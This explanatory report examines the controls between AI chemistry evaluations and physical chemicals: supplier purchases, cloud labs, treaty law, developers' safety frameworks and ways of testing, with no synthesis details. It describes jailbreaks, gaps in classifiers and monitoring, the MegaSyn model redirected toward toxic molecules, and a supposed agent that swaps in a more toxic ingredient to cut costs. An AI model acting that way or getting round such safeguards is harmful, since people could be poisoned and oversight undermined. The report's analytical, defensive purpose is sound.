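# Safeguards between AI chemistry evaluations and real chemicals: purchasing, synthesis and laboratory automation

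## What lies between a model's answer and a real chemical?

Developers of large AI models and outside researchers test whether those models could help someone make a dangerous chemical. These evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or will do when asked. Some consist of written questions. Others measure uplift, how much better people perform a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. The tests mostly produce text and scores. Making a real chemical also requires ingredients, equipment and a person or machine to do the work, and each of these gives a developer, a supplier or a laboratory a chance to intervene.

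Developers increasingly build AI models into agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools. Each request an agent makes to a piece of software, such as to run a search, fill in an order form or set a temperature on an instrument, is a tool call. During an evaluation, the computers, accounts and network connections the agent can reach form its test environment. If that environment includes a working purchasing account or a connected robot, an exercise that its designers thought of as purely digital can have physical results.

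### From a plan to a product

A textile company might ask an agent for a blue dye that does not fade in sunlight. The agent's initial plan would name a candidate molecule, the reactions that should produce it and the conditions for each. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems of this kind, in which a large language model (LLM) controls the process by interpreting the goal, breaking it into actions, calling tools, reading the results and revising the plan. ChemCrow, one of the survey's examples, coordinates tools that look up structures, calculate properties, predict reactions and plan syntheses.

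At this stage the agent is working on a description of a molecule, often a line of characters. A single mismatched character can make the line unreadable to chemistry software and halt the work. One notation, SELFIES, avoids this problem because every string in it decodes to a chemically valid molecule. But Li and colleagues point out that this kind of validity doesn't guarantee that the molecule is stable or that anyone can synthesise it.

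The company then needs precursors, the chemicals used to make another chemical, which it either has in stock or buys. It also needs equipment such as vessels, heating, ventilation and measuring instruments. A person or an automated system has to carry out the plan, which includes noticing when a mixture looks wrong and knowing what to change. Finally, the company has to confirm the product, since a blue liquid may be an impure dye or a different compound. One check measures how much ultraviolet and visible light the sample absorbs, and Coscientist, an agent that can run laboratory tasks, has interpreted such measurements during physical laboratory work. If the result is disappointing, the company returns to the plan, so a real project may repeat the whole process several times.

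For highly toxic chemicals, the steps after planning have historically been a large part of the obstacle, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a 15-member expert group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban. The report lists several barriers, including access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains, and tacit knowledge, which is the experience that lets a chemist troubleshoot, improve and scale up a reaction. It also finds that AI tools now help with discovering routes, selecting reagents and choosing conditions. These tools make planning easier and faster but leave the need for materials and equipment unchanged.

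People disagree about how much a better plan helps someone who lacks the other means to carry it out. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, divide weapons development into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. Getting from a model's answer to a real chemical covers roughly the first three. With funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, they spent a year collecting expert opinion through interviews, a survey and a workshop. They conclude that AI may marginally lower the barrier to chemical weapons for newcomers without changing the calculation for most. They reason that chemicals that behave well in a simulation may react differently in a vessel, that a good design does not confer the ability to produce at scale, and that software cannot supply manual dexterity. They add that there is little incentive to innovate for many traditional agents,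 because existing methods already work.

This is informed judgement from September 2025, and no experiment supports it. Bajema and Zarka also say that combining AI with robots that can do hands-on work would weaken their argument. The OPCW's group, reporting six months later, gives that development more weight. It describes route planning, the choice of conditions and repeated optimisation as tasks that are already moving from chemists to digital systems. The two assessments are broadly compatible, but they differ on how long tacit knowledge will remain a barrier once a machine does the handling, and neither includes measurements that would settle the question.

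### Three connections to the physical world

The simplest link between a model's answer and a real chemical is a person who reads the answer and follows it. The outcome then depends on the reader, and the natural measure is uplift, or how much the model improves what that person can do. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help to novices and "raising the ceiling" for extending what skilled people can do, but an evaluation can measure improvement in either group. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted the danger from novices, because someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't carry out the answers. A user without expertise may also fail to notice when the model has invented something. These doubts apply less to a trained chemist who lacks knowledge in one specialty, because that person can already work in a laboratory and can spot some of the errors.

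A second connection between a model's answer and a real chemical is a purchase. If the textile company gives its agent an account with a chemical supplier, the agent can order chemicals itself, with a tool call much like a literature search. The chemicals may arrive a few days later without anyone at the company having looked at the order. Supply laws and the seller's own checks are then the main obstacles between the tool call and the delivery.

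Software can also send instructions straight to a machine. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Adam, a robot built for yeast genetics, later chose and ran experiments to decide between competing hypotheses. Its successor, Eve, did something similar for early drug discovery. King treats Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, which is automated equipment for which software chooses the next experiment based on earlier results. In the dye example, such a laboratory would mix a batch, measure its colour, use the measurement to pick a new recipe, and continue overnight.

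A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. It can also be "self-driving", a term that describes how the next experiment is chosen rather than who has access. The textile company would send digital instructions to the provider, which would handle every material on its own premises and send back data. Cloud laboratories already operate commercially. The OPCW's group reports that a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, identified 15 organisations that run them.

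A customer who uses a remote laboratory may no longer need to acquire precursors or equipment. The OPCW's group observes that when a synthesis-planning tool feeds such a laboratory, a user could in principle obtain a complex molecule without handling ingredients or operating instruments. Authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. The group therefore expects controls inside the digital service, such as proof of identity, records of use and checks on submitted jobs, to matter more. Limits on the instruments themselves are a further barrier.

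Li and colleagues offer a scale of autonomy for classifying systems. At level 1, an agent assists a person or follows a fixed workflow. A level 2 agent revises its work using computed results, and a level 3 agent uses feedback from physical experiments. At level 4, the agent pursues its own scientific agenda. The scale measures which scientific feedback loop a system can complete without a person, so it is only a rough guide to physical risk. A level 2 agent without access to instruments could still have the login to a purchasing account.

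### Deliberate misuse and accident

The same order, or the same instruction to a machine, can come from someone who intends harm or from someone who has made a mistake. The OPCW's group uses the word "misuse" for both, distinguishing intentional misuse by a malicious person from unintentional misuse through error, lack of awareness or insufficient expertise. It also warns about over-reliance on automated outputs. Calling unintentional misuse an accident makes the distinction clearer, which matters because a control that works against one kind may do nothing about the other.

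Customer screening checks who is ordering a product or service and for what purpose. The textile company rightly passes because it is a real business with an honest purpose, but screening does not prevent harm if the company's agent has proposed a step that gives off a toxic gas. A temperature limit on a reactor may save the careless company from a fire, but it does not reveal why a customer wants the product.

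The warning signs that the OPCW's group proposes for national authorities mostly point to deliberate misuse. They include acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate context, unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, anonymised access for sensitive questions and rapid prototyping of novel precursors. A well-meaning chemist who trusts a wrong answer would probably show few, if any, of these signs.

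An agent can also choose a dangerous means to a permitted end when no person intends harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* argues that nobody should judge an agent safe merely because it hasn't been explicitly asked to do harm. That reasoning about biology applies fairly directly to chemistry. If the textile company tells its agent to make the dye more cheaply, the agent might substitute a far more toxic ingredient. Because the request is innocent and the customer is legitimate, only a check on the plan, the order or the machine instructions would find the hazard.

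### What the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits

Each state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention undertakes never to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help or encourage anyone else to do what the treaty forbids (*Article I General Obligations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or injure them permanently through its chemical effect on the body. A toxic chemical or its precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose that the treaty permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains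 three lists, called schedules, and the chemicals on them are called scheduled chemicals. According to the annex, the schedules identify where verification measures apply and do not define chemical weapons. The criteria for Schedule 1 include either a history as a weapon or a high potential for prohibited use, along with little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities, while those in Schedule 3 may be produced commercially on a large scale.

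Checking the schedules is therefore not enough to determine whether making a substance is lawful. An unlisted toxic chemical becomes a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it, and a listed one may be an ordinary industrial ingredient. According to the OPCW's group, thousands of potential relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. This makes automatic checks harder to design, because software can compare a structure with a list far more easily than it can establish what a customer intends.

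The Chemical Weapons Convention places its obligations on states, which have to put them into practice nationally. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes this duty as very broad, requiring governments to ensure that all toxic chemicals and their precursors serve only permitted purposes. It also warns that production can take place outside factories, in small purpose-built laboratories and even in homes.

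### What the public record contains

AI agents already take part in real chemistry. King describes how Coscientist combined internet search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemical tasks. Li and colleagues describe LLM-RDF, another system that uses reaction yields and spectral analysis while developing a synthesis from start to finish. Neither example shows an agent acquiring dangerous materials or making a dangerous product without supervision.

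Homeland Security Newswire reports that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological-weapons project, procured biological materials, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism or toxin, or released a pathogen. This statement covers only biology, and chemistry has different suppliers, equipment and hazards.

The closest chemical counterpart is the March 2026 chapter on synthesis and automation by the OPCW's group. It discusses the combination of planning tools and remote laboratories as something that could happen. In the best-known demonstration it cites, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reconfigured a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical warfare agents. This work was computational, so it is evidence about the planning step. The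 chapter records no case of an AI agent obtaining or making a dangerous chemical, but it does not say that none has occurred, so it cannot support the claim for chemistry that Homeland Security Newswire makes for biology. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence anyway, because state weapons programmes operate in secret and a company whose agent ordered the wrong chemical might have little reason to announce it.

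## What do AI developers' safety frameworks say about physical chemistry?

The first controls between a model's answer and a real chemical are those AI developers set for themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, each publish a safety framework listing the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Each framework relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards.

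A framework could address physical chemistry in three ways. Its thresholds could describe physical work, such as a model using laboratory equipment to carry out a whole synthesis. It could require safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. It could also restrict what evaluators may connect to a model during a test. These are easy to confuse, but a company can have a threshold for models that can run laboratory equipment without having a rule against connecting a model to a laboratory to test that ability.

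### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sorted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks into four levels. At Low, a model was about as useful to an attacker as a textbook or a search engine. At Medium, it gave experts meaningfully better help with a known threat, for example by supplying tacit knowledge or information about specific suppliers. At High, it either enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat or helped someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI called these boundaries speculative and expected to refine them.

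A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by enabling anyone to create a known one. It could also do so if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new threat without human intervention. This last criterion concerns physical execution, and in 2023 it covered both chemical and biological threats. OpenAI reasoned that automating the whole cycle would allow attacks on an unprecedented scale.

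The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the Low and Medium levels, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research, and put biology and chemistry in a single category. A model now reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use tools and equipment to complete the full cycle for a regulated or new *biological* threat without human intervention.

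OpenAI kept the equipment clause but removed chemistry from it, so a model that could carry out an entire chemical synthesis unaided would not meet that clause, whatever it made. The same model might still reach High by helping novices, or even Critical by helping an expert, because that part of the Critical definition is not restricted to biology. But OpenAI's example of a comparable threat is a pathogen in the most dangerous class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the harm it describes is millions of deaths, so it isn't obvious that any chemical threat would compare.

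In a footnote, OpenAI says that biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it will prioritise biological evaluations and use them as indicators for the whole category. It also promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. OpenAI therefore probably narrowed the clause because it ranks biological harms higher, not because it believes automated chemistry is safe.

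The High level has a different weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI doesn't say whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to reach it. This matters a great deal in chemistry, where much of the difficulty lies in handling the chemicals. A model that helps only 0.01% of novices may only be helping people who could almost do the work already.

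According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development. The framework itself goes further, requiring OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

This scheme was still in use in 2026, and the April 2025 wording on chemistry appears to remain in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI applied the levels to cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability in a new model. It had assessed earlier models at High.

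### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models.

CB-1 concerns non-novel weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such a weapon and then deploy it.

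CB-2 concerns novel weapons and is much more demanding. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. With only the best AI models of 2023, that team would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses CB-2 if it could replace that specialist at every stage, from designing the weapon to dispersing it. The weapon must also be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. Anthropic (2026) says it revised this threshold in May 2026 to match more closely the threat that concerns the company.

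Both thresholds include the physical work of obtaining and deploying a weapon, and CB-2 also includes formulating the weapon and checking that it works. But Anthropic measures how much the model helps people who want to do these things, so a model could cross either threshold through advice alone. Anthropic's policy has no clause like OpenAI's about a model that completes the cycle through equipment.

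In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. A company can apply safeguards as a precaution, so this classification does not demonstrate that the model has CB-1 capabilities. It also does not mean that anyone has made a weapon with the model's help.

Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, at CB-1 as well, so outside scrutiny has moved to CB-2, the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties, expand its human-run evaluations and conduct independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers dates from May 2026 and involves designing RNA sequences. A poor result on that task would be weak evidence about whether the model could replace a chemist with scarce expertise.

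Anthropic commits to maintaining protections it calls ASL-3 for any model that reaches CB-1. They include software that filters dangerous conversations, exemptions from the filters for trusted users, continual testing for ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

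Anthropic separates these plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-2, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass the safeguards reliably or cause catastrophic harm with a stolen model. It does not promise that it will meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

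Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Since April 2026, the framework has also included Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, including CBRN, to catch significant risks at lower levels of ability.

Google DeepMind describes its CBRN category as the risk of models assisting in the development, preparation or execution of a threat. This is broad enough to cover laboratory work, but like Anthropic's policy, it concerns the model's assistance and does not single out models that operate the equipment themselves.

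The company checks whether a model has reached these levels with "early warning evaluations", which test it against specific threat scenarios. Evaluators give the model suitable supporting software and computing power to assess the systems people are likely to build with it as well as the bare model. If a result reaches the alert threshold for a critical level, the company investigates further and prepares a response.

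For misuse risks, including CBRN, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on a model's use to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before the model is released externally. The company states that this requirement does not apply to internal use or further development. Separate security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, write that the company has extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use only for advanced abilities in AI research. An internal chemistry agent with access to instruments could therefore fall outside the safeguard requirement, though the company might still restrict it for other reasons.

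The framework also allows some external releases without a full capability assessment. For example, a small group of trusted testers may receive a model if the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, describes the new version as an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism applies especially to these exceptions, because outsiders can find out little about how the company uses them.

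### Which safeguards can act before a purchase or an experiment

The three companies rely on broadly similar safeguards, which act at different stages. The earliest is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. If it works, the user never gets a plan and has nothing to buy or make. Under OpenAI's framework, refusals should also withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse.

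Classifiers are separate models that examine a user's requests and the main model's answers. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic described a classifier that updates its score while the main model is still writing. An agent's tool calls are also output, so a classifier that covered them could in principle stop an order before it reached a supplier. But it might not recognise the order as dangerous, because the textile company and a poisoner could place identical-looking orders for the same common solvent.

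Account monitoring is slower but can use more context. Anthropic's plan suggested that a cheap model could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one for detailed analysis. Because this analysis happens after the reply, the user may already have the answer, or the agent may already have acted. The delay matters less for a purchase than for an experiment. A delivery may take days, which leaves time to warn the supplier, while a command to a heater can take effect in seconds. Suspending the customer's AI account would not by itself cancel an order the supplier had already accepted.

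OpenAI describes monitoring as a way to stop malicious users before they cause an unacceptable scale of harm, which implies that some harmful help may get through. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to tolerate this. If people can reach a model only through the developer's own service, small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This approach is reasonable for a campaign that requires many attempts, but it offers much less protection against a single successful purchase or laboratory accident.

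Vetted access means checking people before giving them a less restricted model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Vetting happens before any purchase or experiment but, like customer screening, it does not catch a dangerous step chosen by an honest user's agent.

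Under the heading "System Architecture", OpenAI also lists a safeguard in which a model cannot cause harm because its design and permissions deny it the necessary output channels. This would block the textile company's agent from acting in the physical world, since it could draft an order but would have no account to place it with. The restriction works whether the danger comes from a malicious user, a confused one or the model itself, and it does not depend on recognising a hazardous chemical. OpenAI offers it as one possible argument that a model is safe, and does not require it for every system.

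### Rules for the test itself

The frameworks set out most of these protections for models that the public or selected customers will use, but evaluators often work with less restricted versions. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting software, to approximate everything a determined attacker could extract from the model. This makes the measurement more accurate, because a refusal can hide an ability that a jailbreak would expose. It also means that the test runs largely without refusals, which are normally the first safeguard.

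Anthropic has recognised the same conflict. In its 2024 plan, it said that it might need to adjust its usual safeguards for safety testing and would compensate by vetting the partner. The 2024 version of its policy required a combination of access controls and monitoring for safety testing. This requirement is close to a rule about test environments, but it covers who uses the model and what they do with it, and does not prohibit connecting the model to a supplier or an instrument. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current text does not prohibit such connections either.

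| Company | Physical execution in the thresholds | Main safeguards triggered | Published rule against connecting a tested model to suppliers or laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model that completes the full cycle with tools and equipment; biology only since 2025 | High: security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | None in the main text of the framework |
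| Anthropic | People who obtain, make or deploy a weapon with a model's help | Classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, security controls | None in the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Assistance with the development, preparation or execution of a threat | Safeguards on use before external release; security for the model's weights | None in the risk-management process |

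A public framework doesn't need to contain every laboratory rule, and the companies may give their evaluators stricter internal instructions. A sensible evaluator would not give an untested agent a working account with a chemical supplier. But outsiders can't hold a company to a rule it has not published.

OpenAI's example shows why a rule would be useful. Its framework describes evaluations for biological-weapons risk that test how well a system can integrate with relevant tools, "such as ordering precursor materials via the Internet". The passage does not specify whether the agent uses a real shop or an imitation. An imitation can show whether an agent fills in the order form correctly without risking a delivery, which is one reason the design of the test environment matters. OpenAI also mentions "wet lab" studies, in which people do practical laboratory work, as a possible form of deeper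 testing, though its example is again biological.

The strongest published restriction is OpenAI's halt on development at the Critical level, and even that begins only after the company decides that a model has reached it. Evaluators have to test the model before that decision, so the halt can't be in force during the test that first shows the model is at Critical.

### The EU's code of practice

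AI developers now face legal requirements in addition to these voluntary frameworks. Under its AI Act, the EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework partly to explain how its practices align with the code. The framework covers how OpenAI assesses and mitigates CBRN risks, as well as the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers reporting on models, responding to incidents and getting advice from outside experts.

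This suggests that a developer following the code should assess chemical risk, explain how it reduces that risk and report the results. OpenAI's announcement does not describe a separate chemical test or mention limits on connecting a model to suppliers or laboratories. But the announcement is one company's account of its obligations, and determining how much chemical testing regulators may expect requires reading the code itself.

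### Should chemistry share a category with biology?

All three companies group chemical and biological risks together, and Google DeepMind's category also includes radiological and nuclear risks. The grouping is practical because the two sciences share many laboratory techniques, some toxins belong to both, and the same classifiers and access checks can cover both. The grouping is harder to defend when a developer uses biological tests to judge chemical ability.

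The argument for putting biology first is that, in the worst case, a pathogen could do more harm than a chemical. A pathogen can multiply and pass from person to person, so a small release could in principle grow into a pandemic. A chemical may spread through air or water, but it does not reproduce, so the amount made and released limits the harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company worried about events on that scale, with limited time and money, has good reason to start with pathogens.

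But the amount of a chemical is not fixed. Many compounds that people don't normally think of as weapons are manageable in a laboratory or factory but could do far more damage if produced or released on a much larger scale. The relevant skill may then be scaling up a reaction, improving its yield or finding out why it failed. A test built around pathogens could miss all of these skills. So could a quiz on notorious poisons, because recognising a dangerous substance is very different from being able to produce it.

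The disagreement is partly about what the frameworks are for. Poisoning a few people would be a serious crime, but it falls far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the framework leaves it out. OpenAI says that its wider safety measures also address many harms below that level. If an agent ordered the wrong reagent and injured one chemist, that harm would also fall below the threshold, even though evaluations with real equipment need to prevent such accidents.

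There is a strong case that biological threats could cause more severe harm than chemical ones, but that doesn't mean a model's biology score predicts its skill in chemistry. For that, the two abilities would have to improve together, and OpenAI's framework presents no evidence that they do. If they don't, a model that is good at biology might receive chemical safeguards before it needs them, which would inconvenience legitimate chemists. A model that is unusually good at planning and correcting chemical reactions might receive them too late.

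At the lower thresholds, a category shared with biology can help guard against chemical misuse, because a model that qualifies through biology should receive protection against chemical misuse as well. Chemistry is most likely to be overlooked at the higher thresholds. OpenAI's equipment clause no longer covers it, and Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 sets a scale of harm that is hard to reach without infectious spread. A separate chemical threshold could instead depend on whether a model can carry a hazardous process from plan to product, including scaling it up and correcting failures, without requiring harm on the scale of a pandemic.

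## How can dangerous chemistry skill be tested without making or buying anything?

A separate chemical threshold would need a test, but evaluators can't let a model try to make a nerve agent to see how far it gets, so they use substitutes that involve no laboratory work. From roughly least to most realistic, they set the model exam questions, have experts grade its written plans, have experts probe it in long conversations, or give an agent a task with simulated suppliers and instruments. More realistic tests show more about what a model could do, but they also make it more important to control what its tool calls can reach.

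### Exam questions

The cheapest test is an exam. Evaluators ask the model a fixed set of questions, mark its answers against a key and compare its score with that of human specialists. A typical question describes a laboratory procedure that went wrong and asks what to change.

Small differences in question format can change a test's results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a virology exam written by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. When OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 had to pick one right answer, both scored 59%. When they had to identify every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden.

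OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that a developer can rely heavily on exams. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared its scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Format | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions; select every true statement | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
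| ProtocolQA | 108 short answers about errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers about unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused many of the questions, and it might have answered some of them correctly. The last column therefore counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper limit on the model's knowledge. Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test only when refusals are counted this way. With three of the four scores above their thresholds, OpenAI treats the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The company adds that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful, and that studies of people doing laboratory work could change the conclusion.

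All four exams are about biology, and the card's list of biological and chemical evaluations includes no chemistry test, so Astra's rating is weak evidence of its skill in chemistry.

Anthropic's system cards have a similar gap. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, lists only biological results under its CBRN heading. A card from February 2026 has a passage on chemical risks, on the same page as radiological and nuclear risks, but the tests it then names are biological. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

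Some exams test AI models on chemistry. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind used the chemical and biological questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Of the 12 tests that Reed and colleagues list across three developers' reports, only this one has a section labelled as chemistry.

Even a good chemistry exam would leave out much of the work done in a laboratory. Chemists there have to notice when something has gone wrong, but a model taking an exam is told. A model that can correct a hundred separate mistakes may still be unable to put a hundred steps in a workable order.

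### Written plans and their graders

A plan-writing test covers more of the job. The model, or a person using it, writes a whole procedure, and specialists judge whether it is accurate, complete and feasible. Comparing the plans of participants with and without the model measures uplift.

*CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a biological trial of this type. None of the participants, who were PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise, produced a plan that the graders judged both credible to carry out and much improved by the model's help. The summary also lists weaknesses in the model, including a tendency to favor complicated approaches over practical ones and trouble telling workable plans from unworkable ones. This is a second-hand account of a biology trial, so it is only suggestive for chemistry, but it shows that expert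 graders can find problems that an exam can't.

Graders don't carry out the plan, so their verdict is an informed opinion. They can often be confident that a plan will fail, because one impossible step is enough, but confidence that it will succeed is much harder to reach, since any step might have a problem that only appears during the reaction.

Experts are also slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes leave the grading to software. The best-known chemical example is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery system that Urbina and colleagues reconfigured for a 2022 study. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recounts that his company did this after a Swiss government laboratory invited it to speak about possible misuse at an arms-control conference. The team changed MegaSyn's goal to favour toxic molecules, and in less than six hours it produced 40,000 that met the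 team's chosen threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

Another model supplied all of those toxicity values. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, points out that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. According to the review, the study showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but did not establish whether these molecules were toxic.

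People have drawn very different lessons from this study. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a wake-up call for drug-discovery companies. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the software had found 40,000 "toxins" and suggested that such systems could put chemical weapons within reach of individuals. That suggestion goes well beyond the evidence, since the study did not examine whether anyone could make the molecules. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed warfare agents unreasonable, saying that the world already has enough of them. He is probably right that new agents would add little for an attacker, but the ease of redirecting the software still matters because someone could use a similar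 approach for other harmful purposes.

The study involved no lab work, but it still produced a hazardous list of candidate poisons. The team withheld details of its method, and Ekins says the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. He now recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting such work, and asks whether some of it should be done at all. Evaluators who test without chemicals still have to decide who may see the results.

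OpenAI ran into the problem of software graders in biology. In one of its tests, models designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to certain proteins, and another model's predictions served as the answer key. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because it expects to have more trouble telling whether a model has improved or just copied the key's mistakes. In its newest tests, models predict unpublished measurements that scientists have already made, so the answers come from real experiments but testing a model requires no new ones. Evaluators could do the same in chemistry with unpublished records of harmless reactions.

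### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely, follow up on promising answers and look for ways it could help an attacker. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for this in August 2022, including some from chemistry, and described the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The red-teamers asked GPT-4 and search engines the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours without loss of accuracy.

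GPT-4 also often gave answers that were too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained errors that could have ruined an attempt. Longer answers had more errors, and wrong answers often sounded convincing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was mainly a faster way to find and organise public information, and that this was most likely to help people without scientific training. The method is still in use, but these findings are more than three years old and provide little evidence about current models.

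Red-teaming can uncover abilities that nobody thought to put in an exam, but it is hard to repeat and the result depends on who does it. This is a problem when a developer wants to show that a model *lacks* an ability. According to MCNAIR, most of Anthropic's case that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2 depends on the model's failures in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The model did not provide the strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance that the threshold requires. This is probably better evidence than another exam would give, but a different team with more time or better supporting software might have got more out of the same model.

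### Agents with tools

In an agent task, evaluators give the model a goal and tools, then examine its actions as well as its final answer. The early landmark is *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, April 2023), a Carnegie Mellon University study of the agent later called Coscientist. The agent used GPT-4 as a planner that could search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and control a liquid handler, a robot that moves small volumes of liquid between wells in a plastic plate.

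The robot started with simple jobs such as colouring every other row of a plate. The researchers then asked the agent to carry out two common reactions that join carbon-based fragments. They gave it a plate of ready-made solutions, and it looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The agent first used the wrong name for the heating module, then checked the manual and corrected the program. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

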